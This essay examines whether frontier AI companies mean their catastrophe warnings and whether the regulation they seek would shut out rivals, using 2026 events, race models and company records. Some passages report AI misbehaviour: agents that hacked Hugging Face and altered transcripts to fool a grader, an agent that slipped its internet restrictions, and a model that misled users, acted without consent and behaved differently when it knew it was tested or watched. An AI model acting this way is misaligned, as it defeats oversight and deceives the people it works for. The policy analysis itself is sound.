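# Do AI companies mean their warnings, and would regulation protect them from competitors?

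## The two claims and who makes them

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), known as frontier developers, say that their technology could cause a catastrophe. They keep building it, and they ask governments to regulate them. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Critics usually claim both that the executives do not mean the warnings and that the rules the companies want would keep smaller rivals out of the market.

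The second charge uses terms from economics. An incumbent is a firm established in a market, and an entrant is a firm that is new to the market or trying to get into it. A barrier to entry is a cost or rule that makes it harder for the entrant to compete than it was, or is, for the incumbent. Regulatory capture is when rules or regulators serve the regulated industry, or part of it, at the public's expense. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion piece in a conservative American outlet, gives a classic example. The Civil Aeronautics Board once decided which airlines could fly between American states, and in 40 years it approved no new trunk carriers (major long-distance airlines).

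### The exchange of September to December 2026

The latest round of the argument grew out of a security incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could exploit software flaws. The model ran as a group of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* recounts that the agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, in search of answers to the test. They then altered the transcripts of their actions to fool the automated grader. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in a public post that accused the industry of "gambling with our lives".

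Four days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was that, based on the Hugging Face break-in, he thought a more capable group of agents that behaved no better might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed pacing, the companies' word for slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. He wanted to start by giving outside evaluators an employee's access to each company, then coordinate among companies in democratic countries, and finally seek terms with authoritarian governments. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step, the only one it could promise by itself. He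 wrote that some of the coordination would need government support.

Three rivals backed him within two days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised evaluators the same access. A day later, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, he added that the companies could begin without new legislation or an antitrust exemption. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right and pointed to his own July plan for a standards body outside the companies. Elon Musk, who leads the rival developer SpaceXAI, wrote only "Dario is right". Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026) compared the four positions and found that no two had proposed the same thing. These differences matter for the charge of self-protection because an evaluator paid by Anthropic could affect competitors quite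 differently from a federal gatekeeper.

The sharpest reply came on 13 September from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's AI adviser and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. Townhall (2026) reprinted his post in full. He answered the call for a slowdown with "go ahead". He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI were already the only companies at the frontier by market share, revenue growth and capability, so if their unreleased models frightened them, they could slow down without anyone's permission. He said they did not need to suspend antitrust law, replace product liability (the law that makes a firm pay for harm its products cause) with a government approval process, or have evaluators police competitors who were well behind. He singled out METR, a nonprofit that Amodei had suggested as an evaluator, as too close to Anthropic's investors and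 staff to be independent. He said the companies would earn goodwill if they slowed down unconditionally, but if they held out for their preferred rules, they would show that they had wanted regulatory capture all along.

It is a good challenge, but it has two problems. The first is that Amodei's stated worry is the pace of the whole industry, and a company that slows alone may just lose its lead to the next one. Sacks partly met this by addressing both leaders together and urging them to agree not to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people. But antitrust law exists to prevent agreements like this, in which competitors decide together how fast to develop their products. *Against AI Regulatory Capture*, which takes Sacks's side, itself calls such a conversation a problem under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute. Altman's remark that nobody need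 wait for an exemption supports Sacks here, at least for the steps a company can take by itself. The second problem is that Sacks also argued that slowing down would be good business, since it would reduce the companies' liability and please customers who want predictable products. If self-interest explains both slowing down and refusing to, hardly anything the companies do could count as evidence that they mean their warnings.

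Other objections followed quickly. On 14 September Vice President JD Vance told reporters that so many AI companies "begging the government to regulate them" felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse". The remark was guarded, though people have widely quoted it as an accusation. IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* reported that he named no company, did not say what he thought any of them stood to gain, and acknowledged in the same conversation that AI carries risks.

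That day President Donald Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a conference, and told the audience over the speakerphone that the whole thing was a hoax. Huang was milder. In *I'm telling you, it's a hoax*, Raj (2026) quotes him as saying that any company that thinks it is out of control can choose to pause or pace itself, and that predictions of disaster are not grounded in science. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta also trains large models, objected on 15 September that every developer already has enough reason to be careful, because users will not want agents that disobey them and courts will make companies pay for harm. He pointed out that Meta had held back its own model, Muse, for several months without asking rivals to do the same. His disagreement with Amodei was about coordination, and he endorsed independent evaluators,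 as Mathur (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*.

At the end of September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and two months later they called for controls on AI again. On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined federal legislation, including compulsory risk assessments and limits on the speed of self-improvement. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that society limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence and relax the limit as confidence in safety grows. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) notes that Altman called this a high-level idea whose details would matter a great deal. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control.

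Sacks answered within hours, this time naming a mechanism. In the Axios column *AI leaders beg*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote him as saying that Amodei's requirements amount to "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not suit the many small custom models that businesses now use. A fixed compliance cost does not grow with the size of the firm, so it burdens a small company more than a large one. This objection is more useful than the Trojan horse because one can check it against the text of a rule and the cost of compliance.

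### Earlier rounds

Both claims are older than this exchange. In early 2023 OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* promised that the company would operate "as if these risks are existential", and set out a plan to keep releasing more powerful systems and learn from experience. That May, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the development of AI above a certain level of capability. Days later he, Brockman and their co-founder Ilya Sutskever asked for an international regulator with powers to inspect systems and demand audits. Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare* records that they also suggested a collective agreement to limit the growth of AI capability, which is effectively pacing. At the end of the month Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that ranked the risk of extinction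 from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Suspicion of the companies' motives hardened later. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan but useful chronology, reports that Sacks asked in May 2025 what agenda lay behind Anthropic's warnings, and by October 2025 was accusing the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". These dates count against the charge that the companies began warning of danger to suit the 2026 elections or a share offering, but not against Sacks's 2025 version, in which the strategy is a long-term one.

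### Why the claims are separate

The sincerity claim is that the companies do not believe their warnings, or do not act on them. The entrenchment claim is that the rules they want would protect them from competition. Either, both or neither could be true, because the first is about what executives think and do, while the second is about how a rule affects a market once it is in force. People arguing over pacing still tend to treat either claim as proof of the other.

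| | The rule protects incumbents | The rule does not protect incumbents |
|---|---|---|
| **The company means its warning** | Executives fear a catastrophe and back an approval process so expensive that only firms of their own size can get through it. | Executives fear a catastrophe and back a rule that applies only to the most powerful models, at a cost that any firm able to train one can bear. |
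| **The company does not mean its warning** | Executives think the danger remote and use it to sell a rule that prices out their rivals. | Executives think the danger remote and back outside audits to look responsible; the audits catch real faults and cost rivals little. |

Sacks places Anthropic in the bottom left of the table, and Amodei would place it in the top right. The American Conservative allows that Amodei may have some benevolent intentions but concludes that his proposals would produce a cartel, which puts Anthropic in the top left. The technology writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, also takes Amodei's worries at face value, arguing that one can find flaws in the plan without rejecting the message. No one argues for the bottom right, where the motive is poor but the rule is good, because no company would describe itself that way and no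 critic would bother to. That possibility should still trouble anyone who wants to reject a rule because of who supports it.

The claims are connected in one way, because whether regulation would entrench the companies affects how much their lobbying for it counts as evidence that they believe their warnings. If a rule would bring a company large profits, its support for the rule is weak evidence of sincerity, because a company that believed none of its own warnings would support it too. Support for a rule that costs the company more than it costs its rivals would be much stronger evidence. The inference doesn't work in reverse, since even proof that Amodei fears runaway AI would not show how much an audit costs a start-up.

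The sincerity claim also combines two complaints, that the companies don't believe their warnings and that they don't act on them. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* made the second complaint in mid-September, when it observed that none of the companies calling for a slower pace had named a coming model that would arrive later as a result. Anthropic has since announced a six-week delay in training its next model. Evidence of what companies do can answer this complaint. Belief is harder to establish, and people in the same company may believe different things. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their employers' strongest internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. Their fear may be entirely sincere and still not determine what the company does.

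An executive can be sincere about a danger and still be wrong about it. In 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was then research director, withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that it would be used for spam and propaganda. It released the model about nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The Indian Express reports that critics still cite this as a sign that the leading developers overestimate worst cases. The critics may be right, but a warning that doesn't come true is poor evidence that the people who gave it were insincere. Current systems can also run code and attack other computers, which GPT-2 could not do.

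### The critics' starting points

People who agree that the companies are not to be trusted disagree about nearly everything else, beginning with how dangerous AI is.

One camp, mostly investors, officials and executives, thinks the danger is exaggerated, though few of its members go as far as Trump. Sacks said in 2025 that loss of control and mass unemployment were legitimate worries but had been hyped beyond the evidence. A few days before his call with the president, Huang said the AI companies were stressing security problems because they planned to sell security products. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Huang argued at another conference that month that safety is more a matter for engineers than for lawyers, and that the market would discipline careless firms. Huang's interest in chip sales is a reason to check his argument,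 just as Amodei's interest in regulation is a reason to check Amodei's. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* reports that Nvidia's shares fell 3.4 per cent on the day Huang spoke, as investors worried that a slowdown would cut spending on AI.

Some people who make the entrenchment claim don't dispute the warnings. Jack Dorsey, who used to run Twitter, supports independent evaluation and tougher scrutiny of dangerous capabilities, and objects only to restrictions that would let the incumbents control the frontier. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, backed Amodei's evaluators but insisted that a handful of companies must not control the whole effort. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI start-up Cohere and competes with the leaders, more bluntly called their plan "a cartel by any other name".

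These critics name different victims. Sacks defends small custom models and firms behind the frontier. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* begins with start-ups and then names Meta as the competitor with most to lose, because Meta offers open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year, according to the same article, so it can afford an auditor and the argument from fixed costs does not apply to it. A rule that hurts Meta would have to do so in some other way, such as by restricting the release of open weights. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, applied the charge to countries, with the United States as the incumbent and China as the entrant.

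In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, argues that a reputation for caution protects the largest AI companies from competitors even without a new law. He says it makes them look like the safest bet to investors and suppliers of computing power, which leaves smaller rivals short of both money and computing power. The timing makes this somewhat plausible, because Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a share offering, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports. If Rolfes is right, rejecting the proposed rules would not remove this barrier to competition.

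A second camp thinks the danger is real and the response inadequate. David Krueger, who teaches machine learning at the University of Montreal, says that what the companies are doing could kill everyone and calls for an immediate, indefinite, international moratorium on frontier development. He thinks even good regulation is not enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety and advised Coxon before his resignation, goes further and suspects evasion. He says the talk of pacing serves to "dissipate and redirect" the public's will to act, just when the public has finally begun to show some.

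Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the federal office that tests AI models, raised a more specific version of this worry in September. He observed that the companies were choosing their own evaluators instead of asking for more oversight from that office. Stosz now works for one of the organisations that do such evaluations, so he knows the subject but also has a stake in it. In the November essay, Amodei asks for the government to have the power to block training and releases, which answers part of Stosz's objection but, for Sacks, makes matters worse.

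Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, starts from neither position. She objects that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing dangers, such as military AI systems that are already helping to kill people. Karolis Kaciulis, an engineer at the security company Surfshark, makes a cruder form of the argument to TechRadar, calling the threat to humanity fictional and the warnings a marketing move that distracts from automated scams. Shoker's objection would hold even if every executive were sincere and every forecast sound, because a legislature that spends its session on superintelligence may still leave military AI unregulated.

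## Theory: why a company might warn of danger and still race

Much of the doubt about AI companies' sincerity rests on the assumption that people who feared a technology would not build it. There are three common explanations for why a company might warn of danger and still build. It may be in a race that it can't safely quit unless its competitors do too, it may believe that its own participation lowers the danger, or it may use the warnings to advertise to customers or investors. The first two would explain why a sincere company keeps building, and the third would explain why any company, sincere or not, keeps warning. More than one can be true of the same company.

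### A race that no firm can leave alone

In this example, which uses illustrative numbers, two firms compete for a market worth 100. They split it evenly if they move at the same speed, but a firm that speeds up alone takes 80 and leaves its rival 20. A catastrophe would destroy both firms' earnings. Its probability is 10 per cent if both firms slow down, 20 per cent if only one speeds up and 30 per cent if both do. Each firm's expected earnings are its share multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe. Firm A's earnings are listed first in each cell.

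| | B slows down | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 45, 45 | 16, 64 |
| **A speeds up** | 64, 16 | 35, 35 |

Both firms would rather slow down together, for 45 each, than race for 35 each. But A earns more by racing whatever B does: 64 instead of 45 if B slows down, and 35 instead of 16 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An executive in this position could tell the truth about the danger, keep building, and ask for a rule that binds both firms, since neither can get 45 by slowing down alone.

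But the result depends on how dangerous the race is. If the risk is instead 45 per cent when one firm speeds up and 60 per cent when both do, speeding up alone earns 44, slightly less than joint restraint, so A will slow down if it trusts B to do the same. If it doesn't trust B, it will still race, because when B races, racing earns A 20 and holding back earns it 11. If the risks are 60 and 90 per cent, each firm does better to slow down whatever the other does.

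*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds the same pattern in a more realistic game. Two firms can change speed at any moment, and the danger grows as the more advanced firm's capability gets further ahead of what safety research can handle. The firms race when the hazard is low and pace themselves when it is high. In between, either outcome can last, because neither firm gains by switching alone. Firms are more likely to pace themselves if they are patient or if safety research advances faster.

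This limits how far competition can excuse racing. An executive who thought the danger moderate could race reluctantly, but one who thought a race would almost certainly end in disaster should, purely out of self-interest, slow down before rivals do, unless they thought this would hardly reduce the danger because the rivals would carry on and cause the disaster anyway.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how little one company's restraint might achieve. In the model, three labs start with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and end with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they get there in 18 months and run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Under a common limit on the share of computing power that goes into capability research, they take 69 months and the risk falls to about 4 per cent. The gap is so large because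 each lab gets the full benefit of its improved odds of winning but counts only its own share of the hazard that its speed adds. If only one lab adopts the limit, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. Requiring every lab to put a quarter of its computing power into safety research lowers the risk much less, to 54 per cent if they still race.

These figures describe an assumed scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the simulated labs would race at the assumed speed. The model therefore can't show that today's companies are racing, only how much they might gain from a common rule if they are. In the model, labs would also slow to the coordinated pace without a rule if they all published their capability findings immediately,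 because none could get ahead. Gan acknowledges that real open releases fall short of this, because they come late and labs keep some of their research private.

Trust is a separate difficulty. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers firms that face so much danger, relative to their profits, that each would stop if and only if its rivals did. If they can't observe one another well, they end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the others to stop first. Amodei gives a similar reason for starting with evaluators inside each company, which he calls the key step for verifying any promise about pace. The voluntary accord the companies signed at the White House in September provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before.

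### More rivals and more information

An older and simpler model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), shows what happens as more competitors join. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

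Suppose none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win. The cut also raises the risk of disaster, but only if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the expected gain equals the expected loss, at s = µ/(en), or at total safety if µ/(en) is 1 or more. Adding teams makes each one less careful because it is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness.

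With µ and e both at 1, the risk of disaster when teams know no capabilities, even their own, is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. If teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's, it rises to 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. When all capabilities are public, the leading team can take precautions only in proportion to its lead and still win, so in a close race it can take almost none. But extra teams can lower the risk if capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team rarely wins a crowded race. When enmity is milder, making all capabilities public can also be safer than each team knowing only its own.

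Information does harm in the older model because teams learn how close a rival is, which tempts them to cut corners. Better monitoring helps in *Racing to Ruin* because a firm deciding whether to stop needs to know whether its rival has stopped too. An evaluator inside a company would learn both how far along the company is and whether it has stopped, so the evaluator's effect on the race depends a good deal on what it may pass on.

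Gan also finds that each lab races harder as the number of labs grows, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. A company that sincerely accepted these models would usually want fewer competitors, but so would one that only wanted to dominate the market. An observer can therefore infer very little about a company's motives from its wish for fewer competitors.

A company's position in the race also matters. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which people played a simplified race against an opponent. Those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The participants weren't running companies, so the result is only suggestive. But if the result carries over to companies, a leader will find a slowdown easier to accept than a follower will. The leader may also gain more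 from a slowdown, because it can preserve the leader's position. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is willing to accept that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Amodei's company was winning and preparing to sell shares when he called for restraint. The same call would be better evidence of sincerity from a company in second or third place. Altman and Musk, whose companies Karpf ranks behind Amodei's, did endorse the September proposal, although endorsing a principle required little of them.

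### Joining in order to make AI safer

A race can explain why a company is afraid to leave, but not why someone who feared the technology would enter, as Amodei did when he left OpenAI and co-founded a competitor, Anthropic. The company justifies its entry by claiming that its participation makes AI safer than it would otherwise be.

Suppose, for illustration, that rivals will build advanced AI whatever a newcomer does, with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the newcomer's methods spread and reduce the risk to 15 per cent, joining is defensible, even though the newcomer is helping to build something that has a 15 per cent chance of causing catastrophe. If its arrival makes everyone hurry and the risk rises to 25 per cent, joining is indefensible, however careful the newcomer is with its own models. A founder who thinks these are the only two possibilities must be more than 50 per cent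 confident of the good one to justify joining. The founder is judging their own usefulness and has a financial interest in the answer. The 20 per cent is also a guess, because it depends on what rivals would have done without the newcomer's discoveries to copy or its products to beat.

Amodei calls the beneficial mechanism a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes its safety methods so that others can adopt them, and tries to make responsible practices an advantage in hiring and sales. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practice persuaded them, and says that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He also admits that although the strategy works best for the leading company, being ahead accelerates the whole field.

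Zvi Mowshowitz, who covers AI in his newsletter thezvi, argues from that admission that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so draws others into both races. He thinks the safety practices at the "top" are still woefully inadequate, which would make this a bad trade, especially since Amodei concedes that a company can have some of the same influence from second place. Mowshowitz likes the recruiting tactic, but he points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may say they care about a practice because the company does, which would give its competitors a false idea of what recruits want.

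The main question is whether Anthropic improves its rivals' conduct more than it speeds them up. The spread of its safety practices is fairly easy to observe, but its effect on rivals' speed is much harder to establish, because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

The participation argument implies that someone who builds AI only because others will should welcome a pause that includes everyone. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he expects great benefits from AI and believes that people can build it safely. The argument therefore explains only part of his position. He says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that safe AI was possible. Mowshowitz finds no account of how Amodei would discover that he was wrong, and without one an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic would ever act on that promise.

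### Warnings as advertising

Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, thinks the warnings help to sell AI, whether or not anyone intends them to, because they make it sound powerful. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio remarks that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely deal with some work emails. This view may well be right, but it has no bearing on whether the warnings are sincere, because an honest warning would sell just as well. The sales effect would count against sincerity only if it were the reason companies warn, in which case one would expect the loudest warnings where there is most to sell.

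The best-known accusation of this kind came from a competitor. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at finding flaws in software, and offered it only to selected organisations to find and repair weaknesses in important systems. Later that month Altman called this "fear-based marketing". HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe* reports that he compared it to telling people you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on them, then offering to sell them a shelter for $100 million. He granted that some safety concerns were legitimate, but said that fear was probably the most effective way to justify keeping AI in a few trusted hands. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic was at that stage giving participants $100 million in credits to use Mythos,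 although free credits can be a way of winning customers.

Within days of the Mythos announcement, and before Altman's remark, The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly following Anthropic's lead in restricting access to powerful cybersecurity AI* described OpenAI's own plans for a model that only a small group of companies would get. On 7 May OpenAI opened GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026), Anthropic had admitted about 40 organisations, whereas OpenAI gave the public a version with stricter safeguards and kept only the more permissive one for approved applicants. Altman had also said in the interview that very dangerous models would need different kinds of release, so he didn't flatly contradict himself. Still, OpenAI's decision weakens any suggestion that marketing is the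 only reason to restrict such a model.

Doubts about Mythos also came from people with no rival model to promote. The security researcher Bruce Schneier said in the interview *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”* (2026) that many smaller models were just as capable. But Britain's AI Security Institute found a real advance on one demanding test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company. Axios reports that Mythos was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 runs, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon completed it in 2 of 10.

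Other critics think the warnings are aimed at investors. In the Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times, Harrison Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst, treats the September appeals as an attempt to win investors' favour before the share offerings and the midterm elections. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years.

Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October, is a partial test of the theory that the company uses fear to sell shares. If it does, the prospectus should contain plenty of frightening warnings. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But companies going public commonly disclose a long list of risks, partly because disclosure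 helps them if shareholders later sue. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger. This counts against the theory, but it does little to show that the company is sincere, since Amodei's essays sound more worried than the document for which Anthropic is legally answerable to investors.

Warnings can also hurt the company that issues them. If Anthropic's warnings about Mythos were a sales strategy, it backfired badly in June. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that American officials grew increasingly concerned after the warnings. That month they barred foreign nationals from using two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic took both offline days after unveiling them. Two weeks later the government let a small group of organisations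 use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 was still unavailable. OpenAI, at the administration's request, limited its own new model to about 20 approved customers. David Sacks blamed Amodei for worrying everyone in Washington, but conceded that there was some truth in what he had said about Mythos.

Warnings can hurt a company in ways beyond lost sales. Nolan notes that Anthropic's prospectus lists Amodei's reputation and the company's dispute with the Pentagon among the risks to the business. Altman, in his April interview, suggested that talk of doom and Anthropic's remarks about OpenAI had contributed to a recent attack on his home. A company that has publicly predicted a kind of harm will also find it harder to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen it. But courts also penalise firms for failing to warn, so a lawyer might welcome a carefully worded warning.

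Anthropic did not expect the setback it suffered in June, so that setback is weak evidence about its motives in April. It is better evidence about its motives in September, when Amodei issued a stronger warning even though the company knew by then that the government might respond by taking its products off the market.

The history of the warnings also counts against the marketing theory. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before he worked in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said publicly that he feared companies would let safety slide in an arms race. Alexander adds that many of the worried experts have no AI company to promote. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment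 at 10 per cent or more. The survey shows that informed people can hold this view without being paid to, which makes it easier to believe that an executive holds it sincerely. But a company may also repeat an old and sincere worry more often because it has begun to help sales.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Since sincere and insincere companies both have reasons to issue warnings, a warning alone is weak evidence. Economists speak of cheap talk when a statement costs the speaker nothing, so that anyone can make it. A costly signal is an action that is informative because someone who did not mean it would find it too expensive. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much the difference matters. Write S for "the company is sincere", I for "it is insincere" and E for the evidence, and read the vertical bar as "given":

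P(S | E) = P(E | S) × P(S) / [P(E | S) × P(S) + P(E | I) × P(I)]

In a hypothetical group of 100 sincere and 100 insincere firms, any one firm has a 50 per cent chance of being sincere. If 90 of the sincere firms and 70 of the insincere ones issue a warning, 90 of the 160 that warn are sincere, or 56 per cent, which is only six points higher. If 40 sincere firms and 10 insincere ones go through with a costly delay, 40 of those 50 are sincere, or 80 per cent. The table adds two more cases, and all its numbers are illustrative.

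| What the company does | Sincere firms that would do it | Insincere firms that would do it | Belief in sincerity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues a warning | 90% | 70% | 56% |
| Carries out a costly delay | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Carries out no such delay | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| Announces a delay that outsiders can't check | 40% | 30% | 57% |

A company that never delays loses only ten points in this example, because competition stops most sincere firms from delaying too. Critics overlook this when they treat the lack of a unilateral slowdown as proof of bad faith. If the same motive lies behind all of a company's warnings, the tenth adds almost nothing to the first, though defenders tend to count each new warning as further evidence of sincerity.

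An announced delay is weak evidence of sincerity if a firm can fake it or profits from it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, makes both complaints about the six-week training delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and the shares, which had been trading for eleven days, rose about 7 per cent that morning. Tech Trenches concedes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay. It also thinks Anthropic did move something, because the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The announcement therefore falls somewhere between the last row of the table and the 80 per cent case. It would have been nearer to 80 per cent if Anthropic had published the original date in advance and let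 an outside evaluator confirm that training had not begun.

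## The documentary record: what the companies have said and done

For any safety promise, one can ask what the company said it would do, what it would have to give up to keep its word, whether it kept it, and who outside the company checked. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) differ a good deal on the first three questions but are much alike on the last, because outsiders have seldom been able to check.

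### Training runs and models held back in 2026

Anthropic gave up some business in the spring by holding back Mythos. In an October post cited by Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that doing so from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This restraint is better documented than most because it was public that Mythos existed and that most customers couldn't buy it, but the size of the loss is Amodei's own estimate. Despite the restriction, an unauthorised group got into the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

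In July, employees of the leading AI developers published an open letter asking for the means to control the pace of AI development. OpenAI endorsed the letter but, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, said only that the world might need to slow AI down "at some point in the future". Within about two months, OpenAI had stopped training its own strongest models.

Accounts of that pause differ. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* dates it to the second half of September and says OpenAI acted after an agent found a loophole in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), a podcast script from a nonprofit that gives career advice, says OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests because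 a new model, Astra, had turned out to be extremely good at hacking. The two sources may be describing the same pause or different ones. Almost any company would stop after an accident such as an agent slipping its restrictions, so stopping because a model might become dangerous is better evidence that a company believes its own forecasts.

At the end of September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, relayed a New York Times report that the model had not met the company's safety standards. Digital Trends says it wrote better than the version on sale and handled complex tasks on its own. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it sometimes misled users about what it had done. It also continued tasks without checking with the user, and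 occasionally used outside tools when that could be risky.

This was probably the clearest case of restraint that year, because OpenAI had a nearly finished product that was in most respects better than the old one. OpenAI also had self-interested reasons to hold it back. A model that lies about its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, a Senate subcommittee was holding a hearing on rogue AI agents that same week, and Florida was already suing the company. OpenAI hoped to build later models on the same base, so it kept much of its investment despite losing the launch.

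OpenAI had been less cautious with the version already on sale. 80,000 Hours reports that Astra detected about half the time that researchers were testing it, which makes its good behaviour in tests hard to interpret. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. The two decisions suggest that OpenAI will withhold a model when its staff find a definite fault, but not necessarily when nobody can show that the model is safe. Someone who expected undetected faults to cause a catastrophe would want OpenAI to withhold the model in both cases.

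Anthropic's largest act of restraint was to postpone pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of data. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend.) He said that no incident had prompted the decision. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei expected to make up some of the lost time but by no means all of it.

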